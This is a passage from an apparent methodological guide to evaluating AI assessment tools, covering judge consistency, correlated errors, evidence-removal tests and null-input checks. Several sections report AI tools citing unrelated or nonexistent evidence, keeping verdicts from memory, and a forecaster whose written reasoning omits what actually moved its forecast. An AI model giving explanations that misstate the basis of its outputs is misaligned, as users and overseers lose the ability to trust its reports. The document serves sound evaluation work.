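With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays passed according to the human scores but failed according to Amazon's Nova Lite. After the correction, this share fell to 10%, but the share that Nova Lite wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. A single correction can also fail because a judge's severity varies with the quality of the essay. On two of the English sets, all 11 judges tested marked strong essays more harshly, relative to the human scores, than weak ones.

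### A steadier judge with larger errors

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small models that can run on a personal computer. Nine people scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
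| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score above the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA-3-8B was steadier but agreed less with people. The difference in correlation could easily be chance, because the 95% intervals overlap (0.145 to 0.405 and 0.178 to 0.491). The difference in average distance is much clearer, since those intervals don't overlap. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain these results, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.967.

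Two models are too few to show that steadier judges are generally worse. All the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the judges may have scored an unusual mix of poor answers. But the study shows that a judge can give the same score in nearly every run and still be more than 20 points from the human average.

### Asking a second model

A common remedy is to ask a second model, in the hope that it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If that rate held in the invented example, a second model would repeat only about four of the 40 stable errors, and comparing the two models would expose the rest. The comparison would also raise false alarms wherever the second model was wrong and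 the first was right.

Tan and colleagues also used a second model without asking for its answer. They fed the first model's answer into it, trained a probe on its internal states and combined the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) × *s*_first + λ × *s*_second

On self-consistent errors, the AUROC rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Part of the gain may come from using a more capable second model. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best value of λ, the weight given to the second model, was 1, so the combined score did not use the smaller model's internal states.

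The 9.6% figure probably makes a second model look more useful for assessment than it is. Trivia questions have many possible wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong will often give different ones. A tool that chooses between two answers can be wrong in only one way, so two such tools that are both wrong must agree.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on this kind of choice. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were 91% to 93% accurate on 400 pairs of answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For two judges with the same error rate *e* and an error correlation of ρ,

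P(second is wrong | first is wrong) = *e* + ρ(1 − *e*)

With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, this is about 60%. At that rate, about 24 of the 40 stable errors in the example would go undetected, instead of four.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. If the reference answer is wrong, every judge that chooses the better answer appears to make the same error. If two judges each make errors 5% of the time, independently of each other, and 3% of the reference answers are wrong, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels made little difference to their results for a group of weaker judges, but the effect could be much larger for judges that are nearly always right.

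Choosing a model from another company didn't seem to make errors more independent. Errors were about as closely correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Between leading models and small open ones, the correlation was only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, so a panel that mixed both kinds was right on fewer of the pairs (91.5%) than the three leading models voting alone (93.3%). On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

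### When every judge agrees

A larger panel can also agree on a wrong verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the relationship between two sentences. In the main test, the models decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. These labels closely match the fact-checker's three verdicts. For each of 1,000 items, the correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

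The nine judges provided as much information as about 2.2 independent ones, according to the formula for correlated ratings used earlier for repeated runs. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. On the 319 items where all nine gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time. The judges also shared a tendency to see contradictions where most people didn't. The equivalent for the fact-checker would be returning "refuted" when the passages don't settle the claim.

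The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, so the eight extra judges added almost no accuracy. In two further tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the labels counted as wrong are probably defensible. Agreement among judges may be better evidence on clearer items.

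*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence than it first appears to. GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then rated how comprehensive each step of the reasoning was. Agreement among the LLM judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, but their ratings correlated with the students' average ratings at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

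However, the students' alpha with each other was only 0.09. They usually gave ratings within a point of each other, but nearly all the ratings were near the top of the scale, which leaves little for alpha to measure. It also makes their average a noisy target. Treating 0.09 as the reliability of one student's ratings, the reliability of the average of three is

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

and even a judge that knew the true quality of every assessment would have a correlation of only about √0.23, or 0.48, with that average. This is a rough calculation, but it makes GPT-5.5's 0.33 look considerably better. The students and the LLM judges also ranked the three prompts used to produce the assessments in the same order. On conciseness, the LLM judges barely agreed even with each other, with an alpha of 0.08.

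A second model is still useful for finding items to review, because when the two disagree, at least one may be wrong. Agreement between them shouldn't count as two independent confirmations. To find out how many stable errors a tool makes, someone has to check a random sample of its stable verdicts against the material. In the invented example, a sample of 100 would contain four or five errors on average.

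## How is an evidence-removal test designed?

Deleting evidence can expose some of the stable errors that reruns miss, because it changes the verdict the tool should give. The test works only if the tester knows what the new verdict should be.

### The expected result

The tester should write down the expected result for each item before running the tool. Otherwise it is easy to explain away almost any outcome afterwards. The right expectation depends on the task and on what is left after the deletion:

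- The tool should abstain if nothing left settles the question, as in the bridge example without passage 7.
- The score should fall if the tool has to return a number. An essay grader that rewards the use of sources should give fewer points after the tester deletes the essay's only two quotations.
- The verdict should stay the same, with a different citation, if other material is enough. If passage 10 also gave 1932 as the opening year, the fact-checker should still return "supported" and cite passage 10.

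In the bridge example, a verdict of "refuted" would be wrong no matter what text remains, because deleting a passage doesn't create evidence against the claim. If the tool gives scores, the tester should also decide in advance how large a drop counts as an effect of the removal, given how much the grader's scores ordinarily vary between runs.

After evidence is removed, someone has to read what is left to know which result to expect from the tool. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, deleted sentences or phrases from the evidence for a claim and then asked people whether the rest was still enough for a verdict. Human checks matter because automatic methods make mistakes. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, had people check 250 claims, each paired with related text that was supposed to leave the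 claim unsettled. Of these pairings, 10.8% were invalid, for instance because the text did support or refute the claim. On such a test set, a tool that made no mistakes could appear to fail on about one item in nine.

### What to remove

Each common way of removing evidence has a blind spot.

| What the tester does | What the test can miss |
|---|---|
| Deletes all the passages | Whether the tool notices a gap in passages that are on the right topic |
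| Deletes the passage that people marked as decisive | Other passages that also settle the claim |
| Deletes the passage that the tool cited | Uncited passages that influenced the verdict |
| Replaces a passage with a neutral placeholder | Whether the tool noticed the missing evidence or only the placeholder |

Deleting every passage is the simplest method, and it guarantees that no evidence remains. This test shows how often the tool answers from parametric knowledge alone. In real use, though, a fact-checker rarely gets an empty input. If it is checking when a bridge opened, for example, it more often gets a dozen passages about the bridge that don't include the date.

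Deleting the passage that people marked is closer to that situation, but annotators often stop once they have marked enough evidence to justify the label. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* about FEVER, a large collection of claims paired with sentences from Wikipedia. When they built training data, they had three LLMs independently search each document for supporting sentences and added those that a majority chose. This is cheaper than paying people to mark everything, but it misses any sentence that most of the models overlook.

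Deleting the passage the tool cited needs no annotation and tests whether the tool's stated reason affected its verdict. The test can mislead when the tool cites the wrong passage. Suppose the fact-checker relies on passage 7 but cites passage 3, which is about tolls. If the tester deletes passage 3, "supported" is still the correct verdict, and the only fault is the citation.

*ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example of how far citations and influence can differ. A model correctly answered a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality, and it cited the right two documents. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. One of the cited documents had little influence, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations. A single example can't show how common this is, and ordinary variation between runs might account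 for some of the seven changes. Removing passages one at a time can also miss the influence of duplicated evidence. If passages 7 and 10 both give the date, deleting either one alone may change nothing.

A placeholder such as "no evidence available" keeps the other passages in their places, but a tool can learn to recognize the placeholder itself. Qiu and colleagues trained three small language models as fact-checkers, using a fixed placeholder in all the "not enough information" examples. In all 15 training runs, the models scored perfectly on new placeholder examples but never returned "not enough information" for passages that were related to the claim but insufficient. Qwen2.5-7B, an LLM, recognized 96.3% of 54 human-checked insufficient examples before further training on placeholders, and only 1.1% afterward. If a vendor has trained a tool this way, a placeholder test will overstate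 how well it recognizes insufficient evidence.

The tester could instead swap in a related passage that lacks the date, but its new words might themselves affect the verdict. Atanasova and colleagues avoid replacements for this reason and only delete. Their software finds phrases that can be deleted without breaking the grammar, such as part of a date. For example, "The bridge opened on 19 March 1932" becomes "The bridge opened on 19 March". The passage is still about the opening and is almost as long, but it no longer contains the year.

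Whatever evidence the tester removes, the tool also has to judge the same items with that evidence in place, because a tool that always abstains would pass every test in which abstention is correct. Before its further training, Qwen2.5-7B labeled 45.3% of a test set "not enough information," but that label was correct for only 34.5% of the set. Its 96.3% score therefore came partly from abstaining too readily.

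### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

An earlier form of the removal test comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight the words or sentences behind a verdict. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that a model gives to its verdict when it reads the whole input *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted part. The benchmark's two measures are

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

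sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Suppose the fact-checker gives "supported" a probability of 0.90 with all twelve passages, 0.30 without passage 7, and 0.85 with only passage 7. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, because they mean that the verdict depended on the highlighted part and that this part was nearly enough by itself.

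If passage 10 also gave the date, comprehensiveness might be close to zero even though passage 7 fully justifies the verdict. If a tool doesn't output probabilities, the share of repeated runs that return the verdict is a rough substitute.

DeYoung and colleagues also tested methods that rank all the words in an input by importance. They deleted the top-ranked words, in steps from 1% to 50% of the text, and averaged the fall in probability. For comparison, they also deleted words in random order. On claims from FEVER, random deletion produced an average fall of 0.034. Ranking words by attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much it draws on each word, produced a fall of 0.037. Without the random deletions, that might have looked like a small real effect. LIME, which finds important words by testing many altered inputs, produced an average fall of 0.212.

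### Fact-Ablated Evaluation

Deng and colleagues repeat the deletion several times in a procedure they call Fact-Ablated Evaluation. For the claim about the bridge, it could go like this:

1. The fact-checker reads all twelve passages, returns "supported" and cites passage 7. This is round 0.
2. The tester deletes passage 7 and submits the claim with the other eleven. If the tool depends on its evidence, it now switches to "not enough information".
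3. Suppose that it returns "supported" again and cites passage 3. The tester deletes passage 3 too and submits the remaining ten.
4. The tester continues for a fixed number of rounds, each time deleting whatever the tool has just cited.

The test had four rounds after the initial one because accuracy had levelled off by then. In later rounds, the models often cited evidence that didn't exist.

Several rounds of deletion help when the tool's first citation is wrong. If the tool cites passage 3 while relying on passage 7, deleting passage 3 reveals little, but a later round may remove passage 7. The procedure removes only passages the tool cites, so passage 7 stays in if the tool never cites it.

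The measures use only claims that the full evidence supports or refutes. The accuracy in round *r*, written *a_r*, is the share of claims that still get their original correct label. After a deletion, a tool that rightly abstains *loses* accuracy by this definition, so low accuracy is the desired result from round 1 onwards. With *R* rounds of deletion, the three measures are

immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁ / *a*₀

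end-state retention = 1 − *a_R* / *a*₀

ideal offset = 1 − (*a*₁ + … + *a_R*) / *R*

Suppose that a tool's accuracy is 0.80 at first, then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.36 over three rounds of deletion.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate sensitivity | 1 − 0.48/0.80 | 0.40 |
| End-state retention | 1 − 0.36/0.80 | 0.55 |
| Ideal offset | 1 − (0.48 + 0.40 + 0.36)/3 | 0.59 |

All three would be 1 for a tool that abstained on every claim as soon as its cited evidence was gone. The name "end-state retention" is misleading because a high value means the tool retained little of its accuracy, so someone who took the name literally would rank the tools in reverse order. Here the tool kept 45% of its initial accuracy and lost 55%.

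The ideal offset has a different problem. Because it uses raw accuracy, it gives a better value to a tool that was less accurate to begin with. If two tools each keep half of their initial accuracy in every round, and one starts at 0.90 and the other at 0.50, their ideal offsets are 0.55 and 0.75. Something similar seems to have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It kept a slightly larger share of its accuracy on a set of climate claims than on FEVER, both after the first deletion and at the end. Its ideal offset was still better on the climate claims (94.1% against 90.7%), where its initial accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 80.8% on FEVER.

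A fall in accuracy also doesn't show which label replaced the original, because a tool that switches from "supported" to "refuted" loses as much accuracy as one that abstains. Deng and colleagues therefore counted direct switches between those two labels separately. These switches made up less than 3% for every model and dataset. None of the three formulas subtracts the verdicts that would have changed on a rerun with unchanged input.

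### Reruns and irrelevant deletions

A removal test needs two controls: a rerun with the input unchanged and a run with an irrelevant passage deleted.

| What the tester changes | Verdicts that change | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | Chance |
| Deletes an irrelevant passage | 8% | Chance, or the disturbance of any deletion |
| Deletes the key passage | 35% | Chance, the disturbance, or the lost evidence |

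The lost evidence accounts for about 35 − 8 = 27 percentage points. The tester shouldn't also subtract the 6%, because the 8% already includes changes that happen by chance. If each of the two deletion rates came from a separate set of 200 claims, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 19 to 35 points. Testing both deletions on the same claims usually narrows the interval.

The irrelevant passage should be about as long as the key passage and in a similar position. For the bridge, a passage about repainting might work. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that answer questions from a graph of linked facts. The researchers removed everything a system had cited. In a separate run, they removed an equal number of uncited items that it could plausibly have retrieved. Any removal leaves the system with less information, so only the difference between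 the two runs shows how much the cited items in particular mattered.

Plain reruns are too weak a control by themselves, because a tester who has only reruns for comparison could easily mistake the effect of an edit's form for the effect of its content. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared reruns with prompts reworked to change their form but keep their meaning, on tasks where models send requests to other software. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing the form typically produced about 58 times as much variation in scores as rerunning did.

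For example, *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) examined two tools that predict whether a research paper will be accepted. Deleting evidence moved one tool's score by an average of 0.125 standard deviations, up or down. On the 93 papers that also had a deletion of neutral text, removing evidence lowered the score by only 0.031 more than removing neutral text did, and the interval around that difference included zero, so the score changes don't clearly show a response to evidence. The result for the other tool was similar. An audit found that five of the evidence deletions were invalid, and excluding them shifted the second tool's interval so that it narrowly excluded zero. The researchers made this exclusion after seeing the results, so it isn't good evidence of an effect, but it shows that a few invalid deletions can change the result.

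Sometimes a control shows that the model would have given the same result without the change being tested. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), researchers planted text in a passage and checked whether a model then cited that passage. In one version, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims, and for none of them when the researchers removed the planted words. In another version, the model cited the passage in every control case, with nothing planted, because the researchers had chosen passages it was already citing. The raw citation rate in that version therefore couldn't show whether the planted text had any effect.

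Tools that write reports need a measure of overlap, since no two reports will be identical. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) tested a system that writes reports on possible breaches of environmental permits. The researchers generated each report three times with all the evidence and three times with some of it missing, then compared which permit conditions the reports cited. The overlap between two reports is

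overlap = (conditions that both cite) / (conditions that at least one cites)

If one report cites conditions A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, they share two of the four conditions cited, so the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap among the three full-evidence reports is the baseline. If the overlap after a deletion is about the same, the deletion changed the citations no more than a rerun would have.

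### A rerun baseline for forecasts

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, built a baseline for a tool that returns probabilities. Eternis-Forecaster 8B reads news articles, reasons in writing about a future event, and gives an answer with a probability. Their procedure had four steps:

1. For each of 354 questions, they removed one article at a time and renumbered the rest, so that no gap in the numbering gave the removal away. They also made one version with no articles.
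2. They ran the 354 original prompts through the same software as the edited ones, to serve as controls.
3. They generated three responses to each prompt and averaged the stated probabilities.
4. They took the absolute difference between the control average and the average without the article as that article's effect on the forecast.

The test also measured whether the written reasoning changed after a removal. Reasoning at a temperature of 1 differs from run to run anyway, so the test used the three control texts as a baseline. A score based on shared words and matching sequences of characters measured how similar the control texts were to each other, and how similar they were to the texts written after a removal. The change in reasoning is the first similarity minus the second. For example, if the average similarities were 0.62 and 0.55, the change would be 0.07. A value of zero means that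 the reasoning changed no more than it does by chance. Across 1,303 pairs of original and edited prompts, the forecast often changed without a matching change in the reasoning.

The baseline for the probabilities is harder to use, because an absolute difference can't be negative and chance alone makes it larger than zero. Suppose that single forecasts on the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.10, a figure invented for this example. The difference between two averages of three forecasts then has a standard deviation of

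0.10 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.08

and it would exceed 0.05 in more than half of cases even if nobody had removed anything. Sarfati and colleagues count an article as influential if the difference exceeds 0.05. The tester can check such a threshold by running two batches of controls and seeing how often they differ by that much.

All the removals for a question also share the same three control responses. If those happen to be high, every removal for that question will seem to lower the forecast. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole questions when they calculated their intervals, instead of treating the 1,303 pairs as independent.

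### Null inputs

For a judge that chooses between two answers, the evidence is the difference between them. The tester can remove all of it by submitting the same answer as both options. The correct verdict is then a tie, and any preference is a false signal. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls such a preference "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. If the judge cannot call a tie, the tester can run the pair many times. The choices should split about evenly between the two positions, and a steady preference for one of them is position bias.

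Results for blank inputs should be analyzed separately. As a judge, Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text, but stated a preference on all 80 pairs in which both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Pooling the results gives a false-preference rate of 67%, which describes neither case. The fault would not appear in a system that rejects blank answers before they reach the judge.

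A judge that passes with identical text may still pick a winner when two differently worded answers are equally good. Usami and colleagues also gave Llama 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist, showing each pair in both orders. Llama stated a preference every time, and for 58 pairs it chose the same position in both orders, which suggests position bias rather than a difference in quality that the checklist missed.

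A judge can also pass the null test by calling too many ties, so the tester needs pairs in which one answer is known to be better. On 102 tasks, Qwen2.5-32B called a tie for every identical pair, with neutral instructions and with stricter ones. Even with 102 correct results out of 102, the true rate of false preferences could be as high as 2.9%. When one answer was better according to the benchmark, the judge chose it 82.4% of the time with the neutral instructions and 58.8% with the stricter ones. Most of that drop came from ties, which rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 comparisons.

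## What do assessment tools do when the evidence is gone?

Removal tests have given very different results. Some AI fact-checkers gave up nearly all of their verdicts when the evidence was removed, while one kept about nine in ten. The outcome depended on the model, its training, and what else the tool could use, such as remembered facts, a database entry or hints in the question.

### Fact-checkers

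Deng and colleagues used Fact-Ablated Evaluation, which repeatedly deletes whatever the tool has just cited. They applied it to FEVER and to three collections of claims, one each on science (SciFact), climate and COVID-19. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of its original accuracy that the model kept after one deletion, and the second is the share after four. A tool that cited all the relevant evidence, then abstained once it was deleted, would score 0% on both.

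| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45%, 22% | 37%, 1% | 25%, 3% | 34%, 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25%, 2% | 24%, 2% | 26%, 3% | 29%, 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 33%, 5% | 26%, 0% | 20%, 0% | 31%, 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56%, 32% | 52%, 7% | 63%, 27% | 55%, 7% |

One FEVER claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, and the first sentence of the supplied text supports it. After the researchers deleted that sentence, a small Llama model still returned "supported" and cited sentence 7, which was unrelated to the claim. In other cases, models kept the verdict and cited nothing.

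The table supports a weaker claim than Deng and colleagues' conclusion that ready-made models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence they receive. In 13 of the 16 combinations, accuracy after four deletions was less than 8% of its original level. The high figures after one deletion are partly legitimate, because the models had cited only 65% to 70% of the sentences that annotators marked as evidence in FEVER. About a third of the marked evidence was still in the text, so "supported" could still be the right verdict. The later deletions should have removed most of that evidence, so the figure after four deletions is the better guide to how often a model answered from memory.

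By that measure, GPT-4o-mini had a problem on FEVER, and Llama had one on FEVER and on the climate claims. GPT-4o-mini was very likely trained on Wikipedia, which may be why it kept 22% of its accuracy on FEVER and almost none elsewhere. But Gemini and Qwen were presumably trained on Wikipedia too, and they kept 5% or less. A model may abstain even when it has learned the answer, and some models abstain more readily than others. Gemini and Qwen may abstain more, since they were also less accurate with all the evidence in place, when abstaining was always a mistake. On the climate claims, they started at 49% and 52%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini and 69% for Llama.

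The researchers also looked for signs of remembered knowledge inside Llama. They recorded the model's internal state when it read only the claim, with no text, and then checked whether each deletion moved the state in that direction. Deletions did so on three of the four collections. The shift was small on SciFact, where the average alignment rose from 0.427 to 0.456 on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction. Some shift is expected, because deleting text makes the input more like the claim alone. But a retrained version of Llama shifted less, so shorter input can't be the whole explanation.

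That retrained version came from a method called REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning). Each claim appears twice in the training data, once with the full text and once with the evidence cut out. Training minimizes

*L* = −log P(correct label and evidence | claim, full text) − log P("not enough information", no citation | claim, text without the evidence)

so the model has to make both answers likely. Deng and colleagues trained it only on FEVER and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, which used only the copies with the full text.

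| Llama 3.1 8B | FEVER accuracy, full evidence | Kept after one deletion | Climate accuracy, full evidence | Kept after one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 83.1% | 56% | 69.4% | 63% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 84.5% | 96% |
| REAL | 95.7% | 1% | 74.9% | 4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much more accurate but much less responsive to missing evidence. After four deletions, it retained 89% of its accuracy on FEVER. A developer who checked only the accuracy figures would have seen the improvement but missed the loss of responsiveness.

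The likely reason is that the researchers left out all claims labelled "not enough information", so ordinary training never rewarded abstaining. This also makes the comparison somewhat unfair to ordinary fine-tuning. REAL's advantage may come mostly from including any examples of abstention, rather than from pairing two copies of the same claim. Adding ordinary "not enough information" claims to the standard training would help separate these two effects.

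When all the evidence was present, REAL was almost ten percentage points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the climate claims. On the other three collections, the two were within one point of each other. The climate evidence consists of separate sentences from several sources, and the REAL model may have learned to abstain even when such evidence was enough. Ten points is a large loss for a newsroom that checks many climate claims, though perhaps still acceptable for a tool that abstains when it has no evidence.

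All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is a poor guide to how often a current model would keep its verdicts.

### Judges with an incomplete record

Tools often get a reference source, such as a register of which laws are in force, as well as the documents. If an entry is missing from the register, a tool could still find the answer by checking the documents carefully. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether LLM judges do this.

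The researchers used RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards. A newer RFC often replaces an older one, and the publisher keeps an exact index of these replacements. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote a question about which document specified some topic on a given date, and an answer that cited the outdated document. They counted the error as caught only if the judge rejected the answer because a newer document had replaced the one cited.

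The judge could see the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers had removed sentences saying that one document replaced the other, so the judge had to infer this. In some conditions, the judge also saw one line from an amendment record giving the cited document's status. The researchers then deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from this record. For those 24, the line read "in force", although the judge could still see both documents and the correct verdict had not changed.

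The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labeled as an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it. The four judges missed 77 errors when the record included the "in force" line, and they made no comment on 75 of them. In one case, a newer document was titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic". Gemini 3.1 Pro caught the error from the texts alone but missed it when the record listed RFC 1142 as in force.

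Chance is an unlikely explanation. No judge gained any catches when the record was added, and when the researchers resent a large batch of earlier prompts, the scores changed on at most 12 of each judge's 1,152 items. They also repeated the test with a different random half of the replacements deleted. Catches fell again, from 22 to 4 for Gemini, 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5, 19 to 12 for Claude and 17 to 0 for Gemma. Half of these items were the same as before, so the second test is only partly new evidence. The choice of items matters a good deal for Claude, which had kept 10 of 11 catches in a smaller pilot with mostly different items.

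A judge could understandably believe "In force", which is a false statement. But the judges still missed most of the errors with "No replacement recorded", which is true and means only that the record has no entry. They treated the missing entry as a finding that no replacement existed, even though they had both documents.

Shah and colleagues say they can't tell why. They offer three possibilities: the judges trusted a source that looked official, a short plain line outweighed two abstracts that needed interpreting, or the judges took the line as part of the question and not as evidence to weigh. The last two columns of the table favor the first possibility. The line was just as short and plain in those conditions, but three of the judges recovered most or all of their catches once they had a reason to doubt it. (Claude's recovery wasn't statistically significant, since it had only eight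 lost catches to regain.)

The warning also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 correct answers citing an older document that a newer one had amended without replacing. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of these and Gemini to 6. With the record, both objected to none, because the record correctly listed the older documents as in force. With the warning, they again objected to 8 and 6. A judge that weighed the record against the texts should have avoided at least some of these false alarms, so the warning seems to have made both judges switch from relying on the record to relying on the texts. But some of the objections are defensible, because a few of the newer documents introduce a new version of the protocol that a reader might prefer.

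The judges did not report conflicts between the record and the texts partly because they had to pick a reason from a fixed list that had no option for such conflicts. When the researchers added one, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 errors, GPT-5.5 used it twice, Gemma three times and Claude never. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts it had not reported earlier, which is a good argument for giving a tool some way to report them.

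With a complete record, all four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 errors. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48, so a developer who tests a judge only with complete records learns almost nothing about whether it reads the documents.

These results all come from one collection of technical standards, where a new document usually looks a lot like the one it replaces. The judges seem to have relied on that resemblance. Given only the texts, Claude caught 30 of 33 errors when the two titles were nearly identical, but only 7 of 15 when they weren't. Gemma caught 29 of 33 and 2 of 15, respectively. In contract law, where an amendment may look nothing like the original, the judges might catch few errors even without a misleading record.

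### Forecasters

In the tests so far, someone could say what the tool should answer after the deletion, which isn't possible for a forecast. If a model gives an event a 60% chance after reading five news articles, nobody knows what probability it should give after reading four. But a tester can still check whether the model's written reasoning changes along with the probability.

Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the evidence given to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, for a total of 1,303 removals. The size of the change in the forecast was only weakly related to the size of the change in the reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.215 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have on a rerun with every article included, so a user comparing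 the two explanations could not have told why the forecast moved.

Both measures are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation, so the true link is probably stronger than 0.215. Some of the 460 shifts were probably rerun noise, so we wouldn't expect the reasoning to change with them. If removals had no effect on the wording, about half of the cases should have shown no change beyond the rerun baseline by chance. Only 23% did, which suggests that the reasoning usually changed in response to removals, though unevenly.

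A second experiment added evidence instead of removing it, putting one made-up, misleading article into the prompt for each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it for 81.2% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it for 2.5%. These results aren't comparable with the 23% from the removals, although the model looks much more honest here, because a model can't mention an article it has never seen. Only a comparison between runs can reveal the effect of a missing article.

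The researchers also trained a probe on the model's internal states to predict whether a forecast would turn out right. Changes in the probe's output had a correlation of 0.565 with changes in the forecast, compared with 0.215 for changes in the reasoning. The gap is hard to interpret because the first figure includes both removals and planted articles, while the second covers only removals. The 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same are better evidence. In those cases, the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time, so the missing article had affected something inside the model that the written reasoning didn't reflect.

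One possible reason is that the model largely settles on its forecast before it writes any reasoning. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger model from the same family answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions, with almost the same confidence. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. If the explanation contributes so little to the forecast, it isn't surprising that the two change separately.

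### Paper reviewers

A tool that reviews research papers should check whether the results support the claims. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, broke that support on purpose. They took 133 accepted papers on AI and language technology and had an LLM make three kinds of edit:

- Some edits overstated a finding. "Outperforms text-only baselines and prior speech LLM methods" became "outperforms all existing models".
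- Some added a result to a conclusion that no experiment in the paper had produced, such as "an even greater improvement of 7%" after a measured gain of 5%.
- Some weakened a result and left the conclusion alone. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

This gave 391 papers with faulty logic. As a control, the researchers made 540 copies with harmless edits, such as British spelling, small typos or a different layout. They then compared each review with the review of the original paper on the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the score.

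Every system tested gave the faulty papers much the same reviews as the harmlessly edited ones, with no statistically significant difference on any of the three measures. The systems included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models and two reviewer models fine-tuned on real peer reviews.

To check that the test could detect a good reviewer, the researchers built an artificial one that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered the score. Its reviews did change significantly when a flaw was planted. The effect of the faulty edits, divided by the ordinary variation between reviews, was 1.70 for the artificial reviewer and 0.13 for the best real system.

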